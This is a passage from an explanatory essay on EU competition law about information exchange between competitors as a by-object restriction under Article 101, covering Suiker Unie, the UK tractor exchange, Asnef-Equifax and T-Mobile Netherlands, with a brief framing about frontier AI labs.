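# Information exchange between competitors as a by-object restriction under EU competition law, and its application to frontier AI labs

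## What Article 101 prohibits and what "by object" means

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bans companies from coordinating their behaviour on the market when they should be competing. The ban covers more than secret price-fixing cartels. Competitors can break it by telling one another what they intend to do, even if they reach no agreement and nobody shows that customers paid more. The European Commission, which enforces Article 101 alongside national authorities, and the EU's courts have developed this part of the law over some fifty years, in cases about sugar, tractors, mobile phones, bananas, cars and banks.

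Article 101 would also apply to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, if one privately briefed another on an unreleased model or a planned launch. There is no known European decision on such a briefing, so how the rule would apply has to be inferred from older cases.

### The text in parts

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits coordination between undertakings that is capable of affecting trade between member states and has the restriction of competition as its "object or effect". The coordination can be an agreement, a decision of a trade association or a concerted practice. An agreement that meets these conditions is void under Article 101(2) unless an exemption applies, and the companies risk a fine. Older judgments cite the rule as Article 85 or Article 81, its numbers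 under earlier treaties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), or Horizontal Guidelines, define an undertaking as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. A non-profit that sells a service is therefore an undertaking. A parent company and a subsidiary it controls count as one undertaking, so a memo from one to the other is not contact between competitors. Competitors include potential competitors, which are companies likely to enter the market within a short time, on realistic rather than theoretical grounds. If firms already in the market see an outsider as a likely entrant, that is relevant evidence.

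Article 101 covers only what undertakings do on their own initiative. In Ladbroke, a dispute over French horse-race betting, the European Court of Justice held that conduct falls outside the ban if national law requires it or leaves no room for competition (*Cases Ladbroke & Suiker Unie (State Action Doctrine)*, 1997). But companies that coordinate because a government encourages them to are still fully subject to the ban.

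An agreement requires what the Court calls a concurrence of wills, so a policy that one company pursues alone is not an agreement. In the Bayer judgment, excerpted in the European Court of Justice's *Antitrust Cases*, Bayer had cut deliveries of a heart medicine to Spanish and French wholesalers who were reselling it in the United Kingdom, where it cost more. The Commission treated this as an agreement to ban exports, but the EU courts disagreed because Bayer could carry out its policy without anyone's help.

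The concept of a concerted practice covers conduct between deciding alone and agreeing, such as a company telling a rival its plans. The European Court of Justice defined it in the Dyestuffs case of 1972. About ten producers supplied 80 per cent of the European dye market, and between 1964 and 1967 they raised prices three times by uniform percentages, in several countries almost on the same day. The Court explained that the treaty lists concerted practices separately from agreements to catch companies that have not reached an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Parallel behaviour is not in itself a concerted practice, but it can be strong evidence of one if it leads to conditions that the market would not normally produce.

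A concerted practice also requires that the companies then act on the market and that their contact influenced how they acted, but the Court presumes this influence unless a company disproves it.

Large companies can seldom avoid Article 101 by arguing that their coordination does not affect trade between member states, because the treaty requires only that it "may" do so. The European Commission presumes that coordination cannot appreciably affect such trade where the parties together hold no more than 5 per cent of any affected market in the Union and sell no more than €40 million a year of the products there.

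Article 101(1) ends with a list of examples of prohibited conduct, including fixing prices, sharing markets and limiting or controlling "production, markets, technical development, or investment". Because the list covers technical development, competitors who together hold back a technology can infringe the article without discussing prices. The words "in particular" introduce the list, so it is open-ended, and the courts have applied the article to information exchange even though the list does not mention it.

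### The duty to decide alone

The cases on information exchange rest on one principle, which the Court set out in Suiker Unie in 1975, that each company must determine independently the policy it intends to adopt on the market. In the years around 1970, Belgium had a large surplus of sugar, the Netherlands had a shortage, and Belgian prices were lower. The main Belgian producer, Raffinerie Tirlemontoise, could have competed for Dutch customers. Instead, it sent almost all its Dutch exports to the Dutch producers, or to uses such as milk processing, and made its dealers do the same. Over four seasons it supplied about 76,000 tonnes to its two Dutch rivals, Suiker Unie and CSM. The Commission also had documents, including a telex of September 1970 to a German dealer, which described the Belgian group as "in close contact" with the two Dutch producers and not selling for the Dutch market outside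 its usual channel. The Belgian company accepted that such documents were damning, but asked the Court not to take them literally.

The Dutch producers argued that a concerted practice presupposes a plan, because otherwise every company that reacted intelligently to its competitors would be committing an offence. The European Court of Justice held that no plan is needed, but that companies keep the right to "adapt themselves intelligently" to their competitors' existing and expected conduct. They may not, however, have any direct or indirect contact whose object or effect is to influence a competitor's conduct on the market, or to disclose to a competitor the conduct they have decided on or are contemplating.

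That last part is very broad. It covers disclosing a plan without any request or promise, whether the plan is settled or still under consideration, and whether the competitor hears of it by telephone or through a dealer.

In the same judgment, the Court annulled the Commission's finding that a German producer, Pfeifer und Langen, had a similar arrangement with Dutch producers. The Commission had relied partly on the fact that the company sold almost nothing to ordinary Dutch customers. But the documents were vague, and the company may simply have had no interest in looking for Dutch buyers, because German sugar was no cheaper than Dutch sugar and Germany itself ran short in one of the two seasons. Staying out of a neighbouring market was unlawful if a company had coordinated that decision with producers there, but the Court did not find coordination where the company might have decided alone.

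Norda and Velin, two invented firms, run ferries between the same two ports in different member states. Norda's managers read Velin's published timetable, count the lorries on Velin's quay and watch the price of marine fuel. They conclude that Velin will have to raise its freight rates in May, and they raise Norda's first. This is intelligent adaptation, which is lawful even if the two companies end up charging the same rates. Norda has taken a risk, since Velin may leave its rates unchanged and take Norda's customers.

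Now suppose that in March Norda's sales director calls Velin's and mentions that Norda is thinking of raising freight rates by 6 per cent in May. She asks him for nothing, and he makes no promises. In May both companies raise their rates. Freight customers see the same outcome as before, but Velin no longer had to guess at Norda's plans. The independence requirement protects each company's ignorance of what its rivals will do next, which lawyers call strategic uncertainty.

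### Object or effect

Contact of this kind infringes Article 101 only if it also has the object or the effect of restricting competition. The European Court of Justice has held since 1966 that the word "or" makes these alternatives, and it repeated the point in *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), a case about a meeting of Dutch mobile operators. An authority first looks at the purpose of the coordination in its economic context. It has to examine the consequences only if that first step does not reveal enough harm.

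A restriction by object is coordination harmful enough by its nature that the authority need not prove its effects. According to the European Commission's summary of the case law, the authority must examine the content of the coordination, its objectives, and its economic and legal context, including the nature of the product and how the market really works. It may also consider the companies' intentions, although "object" does not mean motive. The authority can rely on solid experience showing that arrangements of this type harm competition or, even for a new kind of arrangement, on a close analysis showing the same. It is therefore no defence that the Commission has not condemned anything similar before.

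The authority also does not have to link the coordination to the prices that consumers pay. The European Court of Justice explained in *T-Mobile* that this is because Article 101 protects the structure of the market, "and thus competition as such", as well as individual competitors and consumers. The court required only that the coordination be "capable" of restricting competition, a test that later judgments narrowed. Courts must now interpret the by-object category strictly, and a company may point to benefits for competition as part of the context if it can show that they are real, specific to the arrangement and significant enough to cast doubt on the harm.

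A restriction by effect requires much more proof. The authority must show that the coordination had, or was likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on a parameter of competition, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. It must compare the actual market with how the market would have been without the coordination.

In the ferry case, proving an effect would take the authority much more work than proving an object. It would first have to decide whether lorries could use a bridge or another port instead, and then measure how much power Norda and Velin had over freight customers. After that it would have to estimate the rates Velin would have charged in May without the call. Fuel prices may have been rising anyway, and Velin's economists would argue at length about their effect on rates. To prove an object, the authority would need evidence of the call, what the sales director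 said in it, and enough about the route to show why advance notice of a rate rise mattered there. That still requires analysis, but the authority would not have to estimate what Velin would have charged without the call.

The "by object" label therefore often decides the case, and it rules out two defences. A company cannot escape liability by showing that the exchange had no effect, because the European Court of Justice held that, once the object is established, actual effects matter only to the size of the fine and to claims for damages. It also cannot rely on a small market share. Competitors who together hold no more than 10 per cent of a market can normally assume that they do not restrict competition appreciably, but the European Commission does not extend that assumption to restrictions by object.

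The boundary between by-object and by-effect restrictions is not entirely clear. Bergqvist, in *When Do Agreements Restrict Competition in EU Competition Law*, complains that the case law has sorted some practices into each category without giving a workable definition of the line between them. This hardly matters for price fixing, but it matters a great deal for information exchanges, which range from anonymous industry statistics to a rival's price list for next month.

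Article 101(3) exempts coordination whose benefits make up for the restriction of competition, if the company proves that the coordination meets four conditions. In principle, restrictions by object can qualify as well as restrictions by effect.

### Who enforces the rule, and what the Court of Justice decides

Since May 2004, Regulation 1/2003, the EU's procedural law for competition cases, has divided enforcement between the Commission, the national competition authorities and the national courts. The Commission kept its central powers of investigation. Its officials can arrive unannounced at business premises and private homes and search computer systems and filing cabinets, as Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids* explains. The Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust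 enforcement framework* (2024). These cover both Article 101 and the separate rule on abuse of a dominant position. The procedural law is under revision. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), a proposal was planned for the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow in 2027 or later.

A national authority that applies its own competition law to coordination between companies that affects trade between member states must also apply Article 101. National competition law cannot prohibit such coordination if Article 101 allows it. Whoever alleges an infringement of Article 101 must prove it.

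Cases reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in two ways. A company fined by the Commission can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. (There was no lower EU court at the time of Suiker Unie, so the Court of Justice examined the telexes itself.) A company fined by a national authority goes to the national courts. If those courts are unsure what Article 101 means, they can suspend the case and ask the Court of Justice, which answers in a preliminary ruling.

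*T-Mobile* began with a meeting between mobile operators in June 2001. The Dutch competition authority fined them in December 2002, and a court in Rotterdam annulled the authority's revised decision in 2006. On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked the Court of Justice three questions, including which criteria determine whether a concerted practice has an anti-competitive object. The Court answered in June 2009, eight years after the meeting.

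In a preliminary ruling, the Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the facts to the national court. The treaty has to mean the same thing in every member state, so the Court treats its interpretation as binding on all national courts. The national judges have the evidence and are the ones who can weigh it. A preliminary ruling can therefore sound as if it finds the parties guilty when it does not decide that question. In *T-Mobile*, the Court held that an exchange has an anti-competitive object if it is capable of removing uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a rival's planned change. The Dutch court still had to decide whether the operators' conversation in June 2001 was an exchange of that kind.

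## Tractor and credit registers: exchanges judged by their effects

Some information exchanges between competitors are lawful, and an unlawful one may restrict competition by effect rather than by object. In two cases about registers, the authorities and courts looked at effects. Tractor makers in the United Kingdom who shared their sales figures lost their case, while Spanish lenders who wanted to share their customers' credit histories got a much more favourable ruling from the European Court of Justice.

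The tractor case led to the Commission's first decision on a pure information exchange, according to *UK Tractors, Paris Luxury Hotels and French Mobile Telephony Operators*. A pure, or standalone, exchange is itself the alleged infringement and does not support a wider cartel. The French competition authority later referred to the decision when it found against seven luxury hotels in Paris and three mobile operators.

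### What the tractor makers knew about one another

Anyone who wanted to use a new tractor on British roads had to register it with the Department of Transport. The registration form recorded the make, the model, the dealer and the buyer's postcode. From at least November 1975, the main suppliers had a computer bureau turn these forms into reports on one another's sales. The Commission came across the arrangement in 1984 while investigating complaints that manufacturers were obstructing parallel imports, which are goods that traders outside the manufacturer's network bring in from another member state.

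The European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) lists eight members of the exchange: Ford, Massey-Ferguson, Case, John Deere, Renault, Fiat, Same-Lamborghini and Watveare, which imported Deutz tractors. Together they held 87 to 88 per cent of a market of about 20,000 new tractors a year. The four largest suppliers held about 80 per cent.

Each member could look up every other member's exact sales and market share for each model and horsepower group. The figures were broken down by region, county, dealer territory and postcode sector, and by year, quarter and month. Members could also see each rival's national totals daily. They gave each dealer the figures for its own territory, so the dealer knew how many tractors a nearby competitor had sold.

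The members told the Commission that registration data were no secret, since they came from a government department, but their own papers contradicted this. In 1981 International Harvester, which Case later took over, told its dealers to treat any form showing market shares as a "security document". The chairman of a members' meeting in 1983 described the exchange as "a collection of swapping decisions". The Commission also found nothing to suggest that the department would have given individual companies figures on named competitors.

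### Why sales figures were enough

The reports contained no prices. In the Commission's view this did not help the members' case, because prices were easy to find out. Manufacturers had list prices, and a telephone call to a dealer was enough to learn the usual discount. But a supplier could not easily find out how many tractors each rival had sold, or where.

Suppose a dealer in Norfolk quietly takes £1,000 off one model in April. Without the exchange, rival manufacturers notice only that their own sales are a little weak. They do not know which competitor or model is taking their customers, so they may have to offer larger discounts on several models in several counties. With the exchange, they can see by May which model is gaining sales and in which postcodes, and can match the discount only there. The dealer gains a few weeks' extra sales and then has a lower margin. A dealer who expects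 this has little reason to cut the price.

The Commission argued that the exchange threatened "hidden competition". It reasoned that because there were so few large suppliers, they competed actively only if they could keep their moves secret for a while.

The same data would do less harm in a market with many small sellers, where one seller's reaction to the figures is a poor guide to what the rest will do, and openness may even make competition stronger. Openness also helps buyers who can compare offers, but farmers saw almost none of these figures. John Deere cited an earlier case in which the Court had held that wood pulp producers' quarterly price announcements did not in themselves break the rules. The Court replied that those announcements were useful to purchasers, whereas only the members received the tractor reports.

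The exchange also made it harder to enter the market. A tractor maker needed about 120 sales outlets to cover the country, because farmers wanted a repair shop within 25 to 35 kilometres. Membership was open to every manufacturer and importer, but that did not solve the problem. A newcomer that stayed out knew less than its established rivals, and if it joined, they could watch its first sales territory by territory and respond.

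A separate set of reports tracked dealers' sales outside their own territories. Until September 1988 the bureau also sent manufacturers the forms for parallel imports, and some members used them to trace the source of imported tractors and stop the supply.

### Old figures and small numbers

The members reasonably objected that the data described past sales, not plans. The Commission answered that demand for tractors was stable or falling, so recent sales were a good guide to what a competitor would do next. It accepted that figures lose this value with age, and allowed the members to exchange one-year-old figures on named competitors once a year, broken down by model, for the whole country, for ten agricultural regions or by type of land use. The Commission still cites the decision in its guidelines as an example of treating company data more than a year old as historical, although it now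 assesses age case by case.

The Commission did not object to industry totals, even weekly ones for a postcode sector, as long as each figure covered at least ten tractors. Below that number, a supplier could work out a rival's sales by subtraction. For example, if seven tractors of a certain size were sold in a territory with only two active suppliers, the supplier that had sold four knew that the other had sold three.

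These concessions also weakened the members' claim to an exemption. The members said they needed the detailed figures to develop products, plan production and supervise dealers. The Commission replied that each member's own figures and industry totals were enough, and three of the eight members had already said they could work with a reduced exchange of that kind. The Commission refused the exemption and ordered the members to end the infringement, but imposed no fine.

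### An effect that nobody measured

Nobody argued that the exchange had an anti-competitive object, so the case depended on its effects. The Commission never estimated what tractors would have cost without the exchange. It said the members' market shares would have been different, but that it was "impossible in practice" to prove by how much. It inferred harm from the market's concentration, the difficulty of entry, the near-absence of imports from outside the Community and the detail of the data.

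John Deere challenged this in what is now the General Court and then in the Court of Justice, arguing that the article does not prohibit purely potential effects. In *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), the Court of Justice held that an authority may count potential effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission's failure to prove an actual effect did not matter. Only an agreement with an insignificant effect on the market would escape the prohibition.

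An effects case can therefore be easier to prove than the ferry example suggested, at least where a few companies hold almost the whole market. The Commission could not show that the exchange had kept British prices high, and John Deere could not show that they were lower than on the continent. John Deere also claimed that newcomers had won more than 30 per cent of the market since the exchange began, but the General Court had held that even a high number of entrants would not be significant, and the Court of Justice upheld its reasoning.

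The courts also gave the Commission considerable discretion on the economics. Each side had its own expert, and the General Court preferred the account of the market given by the Commission's expert. The *Opinion of Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer* (1997), which gave the Court independent advice before it decided, supported letting judges intervene only if the Commission had made a manifest error. He did not think the Commission should have had to work out the prices and market shares that each supplier would have had without the exchange.

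The Court dismissed the appeal and a connected one by New Holland Ford, as Farmers Weekly's *Tractor makers lose European appeals* (1998) reported. It held that the exchange was liable to harm competition because it reduced or removed uncertainty about how the market worked. The Court later relied on this formula in *T-Mobile*, where the question was whether an exchange restricted competition by object.

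### The Spanish credit register

In May 1998 Asnef-Equifax, a Spanish credit information company, asked the national competition authorities to authorise a register of borrowers. Lenders would use it to check whether an applicant had missed payments or gone bankrupt, and what the applicant still owed and had pledged as security. Spain's central bank already ran a similar register, but it left out smaller loans.

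In November 1999, Spain's competition tribunal approved the plan for five years. The tribunal required Asnef-Equifax to admit all financial institutions on equal terms, for a fee, and not to disclose which lender had made which loan. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the approval, and a Spanish court annulled it, relying partly on the tractor judgment. The Spanish Supreme Court doubted that the same reasoning applied to a market with many lenders, and referred the question to the Court of Justice.

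In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that a credit register does not by its very nature have the object of restricting competition. Its essential purpose is to tell lenders about borrowers. A lender normally knows less than the applicant about whether the applicant will repay. A register narrows that gap, which should reduce defaults and make the credit market work better.

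Suppose ten people each borrow €1,000 and one of them will repay nothing. A lender that cannot tell which one has to recover the lost €1,000 from the other nine, or about €111 each. With a register, it may be able to refuse the bad risk or charge that borrower more, and offer the others better terms. A register also makes it easier for customers to change banks and for new lenders to enter the market, because a customer's own bank is no longer the only one that knows the customer pays on time.

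The Spanish court still had to examine the effects. The Court of Justice told it that a register of this kind would not, in principle, restrict competition if it met three conditions:

- **The market is not highly concentrated.** Where there are only a few lenders, some kinds of information can reveal each one's position and strategy and make collusion easier. The Supreme Court had described the Spanish market as fragmented, but it had to verify this.
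- **The register does not identify lenders, directly or indirectly.** An entry showing that a builder owes €200,000 is about the builder. If it also names the bank, competitors can add up such entries and see how heavily that bank is lending to builders.
- **All lenders have access on equal terms, in law and in practice.** A lender shut out of the register would judge risks with less information than its competitors, and new lenders would find it harder to enter.

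Access to a database matters most when it covers nearly the whole market. The European Commission cites its 2022 decision in Insurance Ireland, where the participants in the exchange held 98 per cent of the market. Its guidelines accept a fee for access, as long as the fee is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory.

Ausbanc also worried that lenders who read the same file would all treat the applicant in the same way. The Court held that a shared register alone does not prove a boycott, because each lender can still decide for itself what to do about the risk. It accepted that some applicants might pay more or be refused. If the register restricted competition, harm to those applicants would not rule out an exemption, because the test is the overall effect on consumers in the market, not the effect on each of them.

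### A bad debtor and a business plan

The factors the Court listed in *Asnef-Equifax* include the type of information, how often companies exchange it and the structure of the market. The Commission's current guidelines use much the same list.

| | Tractor exchange | Credit register |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of the data** | Competitors' own sales | Borrowers' debts and payment records |
| **Age** | Recent, with some figures daily | Past payments and outstanding balances |
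| **Detail** | Model, dealer territory and postcode sector | Individual borrowers |
| **Identifiable competitors** | Yes | No |
| **Access** | Open to all suppliers, but not to farmers | Open to all lenders on equal terms |
| **Market** | Eight members with 87 to 88 per cent | Fragmented, according to the Spanish Supreme Court |

The results differed because the detailed information in the credit register concerned borrowers and did not show what any particular lender was doing. The age and level of detail of the information do not explain the difference, since the register contained up-to-date information on named people and would have been of little use without it.

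The Court expressed this as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. The register reduced uncertainty about whether applicants would default, but not about "the risks of competition". Default is a risk that every lender faces and none of them created. Even when lenders share information about a borrower, each still has to guess whether its competitors will refuse the loan, ask for more security or accept the risk at a higher rate. The tractor reports removed that kind of uncertainty, because each manufacturer could see how its rivals were doing and how well their latest moves had worked.

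Norda and Velin, the two invented ferry companies, carry lorries for many of the same hauliers. If Norda reports to a shared register that a certain haulier has left three invoices unpaid, Velin learns about that haulier's payment record. Velin can still offer credit, ask for payment in advance or turn the lorries away, and Norda does not know which it will choose. If Norda's sales director adds that Norda will demand cash from all hauliers from June, Velin also learns Norda's future terms of business, and disclosing those terms alongside the unpaid invoices carries no less legal risk than disclosing them alone.

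The separation is also harder to maintain on their route than it was in Spain. Removing the names from the register would achieve little with only two ferry companies, because Velin knows which invoices are its own and can attribute the rest to Norda. Velin could then estimate how much credit Norda gives and to whom. The Commission insisted on at least ten tractors because of the same kind of subtraction.

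## T-Mobile Netherlands: how a single meeting can suffice

*T-Mobile Netherlands* (case C-8/08) concerned a single meeting between mobile operators, whereas the tractor makers had exchanged sales figures for about sixteen years when the Commission stopped them. The Dutch competition authority, the NMa, had fined the operators without examining the meeting's effect on the market, and the European Court of Justice had to decide whether the law allowed this.

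### Five operators and the dealers' commission

In 2001 five companies had their own mobile networks in the Netherlands. KPN held 42.1 per cent of the market, Libertel-Vodafone 26.1 per cent, Telfort 11.4 per cent, Ben (later T-Mobile) 10.6 per cent and Dutchtone (later Orange) 9.7 per cent. A sixth network was not foreseeable because the state had issued no further licences. A newcomer could sell mobile services only through an agreement with one of the five.

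Customers either bought prepaid credit or took out a postpaid subscription, with a fixed fee and a bill for calls afterwards. Dealers sold many of these subscriptions, and the operator paid them a commission. According to the NMa, dealers set their retail prices partly based on that commission, so a customer could pay more for a phone with a subscription if the operators paid dealers less.

Representatives of the operators met on 13 June 2001 and discussed, among other things, cutting the standard commission for postpaid subscriptions from about 1 September. Confidential information came up in the discussion. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that Vodafone had told its competitors that it planned to lower the commission. The NMa began investigating after signs, some of them in the media, that the operators intended to cut commissions in about September.

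In December 2002 the authority found that the five operators had either made an agreement or engaged in a concerted practice. It did not have to decide which, because the test for an anti-competitive object is the same for both.

### Potential harm is enough

The case reached the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for competition cases, which doubted the authority's approach. It thought a practice had an anti-competitive object only if experience showed that such practices always, or almost always, harmed competition, whatever the market was like. An authority would therefore always have to look at the effects, at least to make sure it was not condemning something harmless. The tribunal also pointed out that the operators had discussed what they paid dealers, not what they charged customers.

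The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held at paragraph 31 that a concerted practice has an anti-competitive object if it has "the potential to have a negative impact on competition". The practice must be capable of restricting competition in the individual case, given its legal and economic context. The Court repeated this at paragraph 43, in its answer to the tribunal's first question.

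At paragraphs 36 to 39, the Court held that a by-object restriction does not require a direct link to consumer prices. Article 101 lists the direct or indirect fixing of "purchase or selling prices" among its examples, and a dealer's commission is the price an operator pays for the dealer's services. The Court also agreed with the Dutch government that the commission was evidently a decisive factor in what the customer paid.

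Vodafone argued that market conditions would have forced the operators to reduce commissions in any event, so the meeting could not have had the object of restricting competition. The Court accepted at paragraph 40 that companies may adapt to what they expect their competitors to do. But it held at paragraph 41 that an exchange has an anti-competitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the "timing, extent and details" of a change a company is going to make.

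This answers Vodafone's point even if Vodafone was right about the market. All five operators may have thought in June that commissions were too high, but none could know from market conditions alone which competitor would cut them first, in which month and by how much. An operator that cut its commission too early or too deeply could lose its dealers' goodwill, and with it some customers, to operators that still paid the old rate.

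In its formal answer, the Court used much broader wording. It left out timing, extent and details, and referred only to uncertainties "concerning the intended conduct" of the companies. For example, a competitor's remark that it will "probably do something about commissions one day" removes a little uncertainty about its intended conduct, but hardly any about when it will act or how far it will go.

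### The presumption of causal connection

A concerted practice also requires that the contact influenced what the companies then did on the market. This is the hardest element to prove, because the evidence is mostly what the companies' own managers were thinking.

The Court had dealt with this problem in 1999 in *Anic* and *Hüls*, two appeals about a cartel in polypropylene, a common plastic. It held that companies which take part in concerted action and remain active on the market are presumed to take account of what they learned from their competitors. Companies can rebut this "presumption of causal connection", but they have to produce the evidence. The Court added that the presumption applies all the more when companies coordinate regularly over a long period, as the polypropylene producers had done.

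The Dutch tribunal's second question was whether it had to apply this presumption. EU law generally leaves rules of evidence to the member states, as long as those rules do not make EU rights practically impossible to enforce. T-Mobile, KPN and Vodafone argued that the presumption was a rule of evidence, so a Dutch court could apply Dutch rules instead. The Dutch government and the Commission replied that the presumption was part of what "concerted practice" means.

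The Court agreed with the government and the Commission. It held at paragraphs 51 to 53 that the presumption stems from the treaty article itself, so every national court must apply it. Otherwise the same telephone call could be an infringement in one member state and lawful in another because their courts divided the burden of proof differently.

After the ruling, an authority still has to prove that the company took part in the contact. The presumption only connects a proven contact to the conduct that followed, and Regulation 1/2003 does not affect national rules on the standard of proof.

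### Why one meeting can be enough

Finally, the operators argued that the presumption came from cases about companies that had met for years and should apply only to similar facts. They thought it irrational to assume that a company would base its conduct on what it had heard at a single meeting, especially one with a legitimate purpose.

The Court answered at paragraph 58 that regular contact strengthens the presumption but is not required for it. If it were, a single exchange could never infringe Article 101, however much the companies learned from it. At paragraph 60, the Court explained that the number of meetings companies need depends on what they want to coordinate and on the market. A cartel that manages many aspects of its members' business may need regular meetings over a long period, but one meeting may be enough for a one-off change to a single parameter of competition.

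A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an operator earns €250 from each new subscriber before paying the dealer, and sells 10,000 subscriptions a month through dealers:

- **Nobody cuts.** With a commission of €100, the operator makes €1.5 million a month.
- **It cuts alone.** It lowers the commission to €70, and dealers start recommending its competitors. Its sales fall to 6,000 and it makes €1.08 million.
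- **All five cut.** Dealers have no reason to prefer anyone else, so it still sells 10,000 subscriptions and makes €1.8 million.

The operator gains €300,000 a month from cutting the commission if the others follow and loses €420,000 if they do not. The cut is therefore worth the risk only if the operator thinks the chance that they will follow is higher than about 58 per cent. It may well leave the commission at €100 if it has to guess, but it can be much more confident if its competitors tell it in June that they are also considering a cut in September. It does not need a second meeting, because the dealers will soon find out which operators have cut.

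Market structure also matters. In the Netherlands, one meeting could bring together all five companies with a network, and no outsider was about to build a sixth network. In a market with fifty sellers, five who met would learn little about what the other forty-five would do.

The Court therefore held at paragraph 62 that the presumption applies even if the concerted action results from a single meeting. It said at paragraph 61 that what counts is whether the meeting gave the companies the opportunity to take account of the information and to replace the risks of competition with cooperation.

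### How a company could rebut the presumption

The company has to show that the contact did not affect its own conduct. Showing that the contact did not affect the market is no defence to a restriction by object. KPN would have needed evidence that it set its commission without using what it had heard in June, and could not have relied on proof that customers paid the same for their phones in October as in August.

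In the ferry example, Norda called Velin in March about a possible 6 per cent rise in May. Suppose the minutes of Velin's February board meeting record a decision to raise its own rates by 6 per cent on 1 May, and Velin does so. The minutes are good evidence that the call changed nothing, but they may not settle the matter. An authority could reply that Velin would have reconsidered in April if it had not known that Norda was going to do the same. If the minutes record only "an increase in the spring", they are much weaker evidence, since the call may have supplied the date and the percentage.

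Velin might still be liable if it left its rates unchanged. The presumption is that a company took account of the information, not that it copied its competitor. A company that knows its rival is about to raise its prices may keep its own down to take the rival's customers. That is better for customers than a joint increase, but Velin would still have used what Norda told it.

*Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same online booking system, whose administrator had sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it had systematically given discounts above the cap. An agency could also avoid liability by public distancing, which means objecting clearly or reporting the matter to the authorities.

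A company that stayed silent and kept no records will find it hard to prove, often years later, that the exchange did not influence its decisions. But the alternative would be to make the authority prove what the company's managers were thinking, when only the company has their emails, drafts and budgets.

### What happened to the operators

At paragraph 42 the Court of Justice left the facts of the June 2001 meeting to the Dutch tribunal.

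On 31 December 2007, the day it referred its questions to the European Court of Justice, the tribunal ruled that the NMa had not sufficiently established Orange's participation, and the NMa cancelled Orange's fine. Yet all five operators had sent representatives to the meeting, according to the Court's *A single meeting between companies may constitute a concerted practice* (2009). The presumption could not make up for the missing proof, because it applies only to companies that took part in the concerted action.

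The tribunal ruled on the remaining operators on 12 August 2010, concluding from the Luxembourg judgment that a single meeting about commissions could be an infringement. The operators had the chance to prove that the meeting had no connection with what they did afterwards but, according to the NMa, failed to do so. The NMa still had to reconsider the fines. It announced new ones on 27 October 2011 (MLex, *NMa reimposes fines on mobile operators for cartel agreements in 2001*, 2011), more than ten years after the meeting.

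| Operator | Market share in 2001 | Fine in 2002 | Fine in 2004 | Fine in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KPN** | 42.1% | €31.3 million | €12.63 million | €7.933 million |
| **Vodafone** | 26.1% | €24 million | €10.32 million | €3.717 million |
| **Telfort (O2 in 2002)** | 11.4% | €6 million | €4.492 million | None |
| **T-Mobile (formerly Ben)** | 10.6% | €15.2 million | €14.828 million | €4.599 million |
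| **Orange (formerly Dutchtone)** | 9.7% | €11.5 million | €9.898 million | None |
| **Total** | | €88 million | €52.168 million | €16.249 million |

The original total of €88 million was the highest fine the authority had imposed under the Dutch Competition Act. It fined Ben and Vodafone more heavily because it believed they had taken the initiative.

The first reduction, in 2004, concerned the turnover used to calculate the fines, not the law on information exchange. The NMa had based the fines on turnover from subscriptions that earned dealers a commission. KPN and Vodafone then showed that they sold many subscriptions online or in their own shops, so the NMa cut their fines by more than half. This probably explains why T-Mobile, with a much smaller market share, ended up with a higher fine than Vodafone.

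The fines were reduced in 2011 for several reasons. The tribunal considered the infringement less serious than the NMa had. The NMa explained that it had established the infringement only for postpaid subscriptions, not for prepaid packages. The proceedings had also exceeded reasonable time limits. Telfort no longer faced a fine, which Computable attributed to a lack of proof that it had taken part. KPN, T-Mobile and Vodafone could still challenge the new decisions.

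Chris Fonteijn, the authority's chairman, said the Court had made it clear that operators may never exchange information about dealer commissions, "not even once". This goes further than the Court did. It held that a single meeting may be enough for an infringement, depending on the market and on what the companies disclose.

### The objection to "capable"

The usual criticism of *T-Mobile* is that its test covers almost everything. Nearly any conversation between competitors removes some uncertainty, and with enough effort one can imagine circumstances in which it might harm competition. If the capacity to cause harm is enough, a company cannot safely tell a competitor anything about its business.

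The test also makes it hard to distinguish restrictions by object from restrictions by effect. In the tractor case, the Court had accepted that potential effects count when an authority tries to prove a restriction by effect. If a restriction by object also requires only potential harm, the two tests start to look alike, except that an authority relying on object can skip most of the economic analysis. An authority would then have little reason to try to prove a restriction by effect.

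Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court in *T-Mobile*, had defended the broad approach by comparing it with the law on drink-driving. A drunk driver commits an offence even if the road is empty and no accident happens. The law punishes the risk because waiting for an accident would be too late, and it would often be impossible to prove how close the driver came to one. In the same way, she argued, companies that coordinate with an anti-competitive object are liable whether or not anyone suffers harm. Such a rule also lets companies know in advance what they must not do and saves authorities and courts a great deal of work.

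Regulation 1/2003 had recently given national authorities and courts a much larger role in enforcement, and she also warned that relaxing the rules could put the internal market and consumers at risk.

The drink-driving comparison explains why an authority need not wait for harm, but it does not justify a test as loose as whether conduct is "capable" of causing harm, since even a sober driver is capable of causing an accident. Drink-driving laws are acceptable because long experience shows that alcohol makes accidents much more likely, and because they set a limit that drivers can know. An equivalent rule for companies would need a threshold of danger and some reason to believe that the conduct in question usually exceeds it.

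*T-Mobile* contained the beginnings of such a threshold. At paragraph 28, the Court wrote that an authority must examine the consequences of a practice if its terms do not reveal a "sufficiently deleterious" effect on competition. The Court also required attention to the economic context, and described the Dutch market as a highly concentrated oligopoly. But it did not explain how this fitted with its statement, three paragraphs later, that potential harm was sufficient. It repeated that statement as late as 2013, in *Allianz Hungária*, a case about car insurers and repair shops.

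### The two bank card cases

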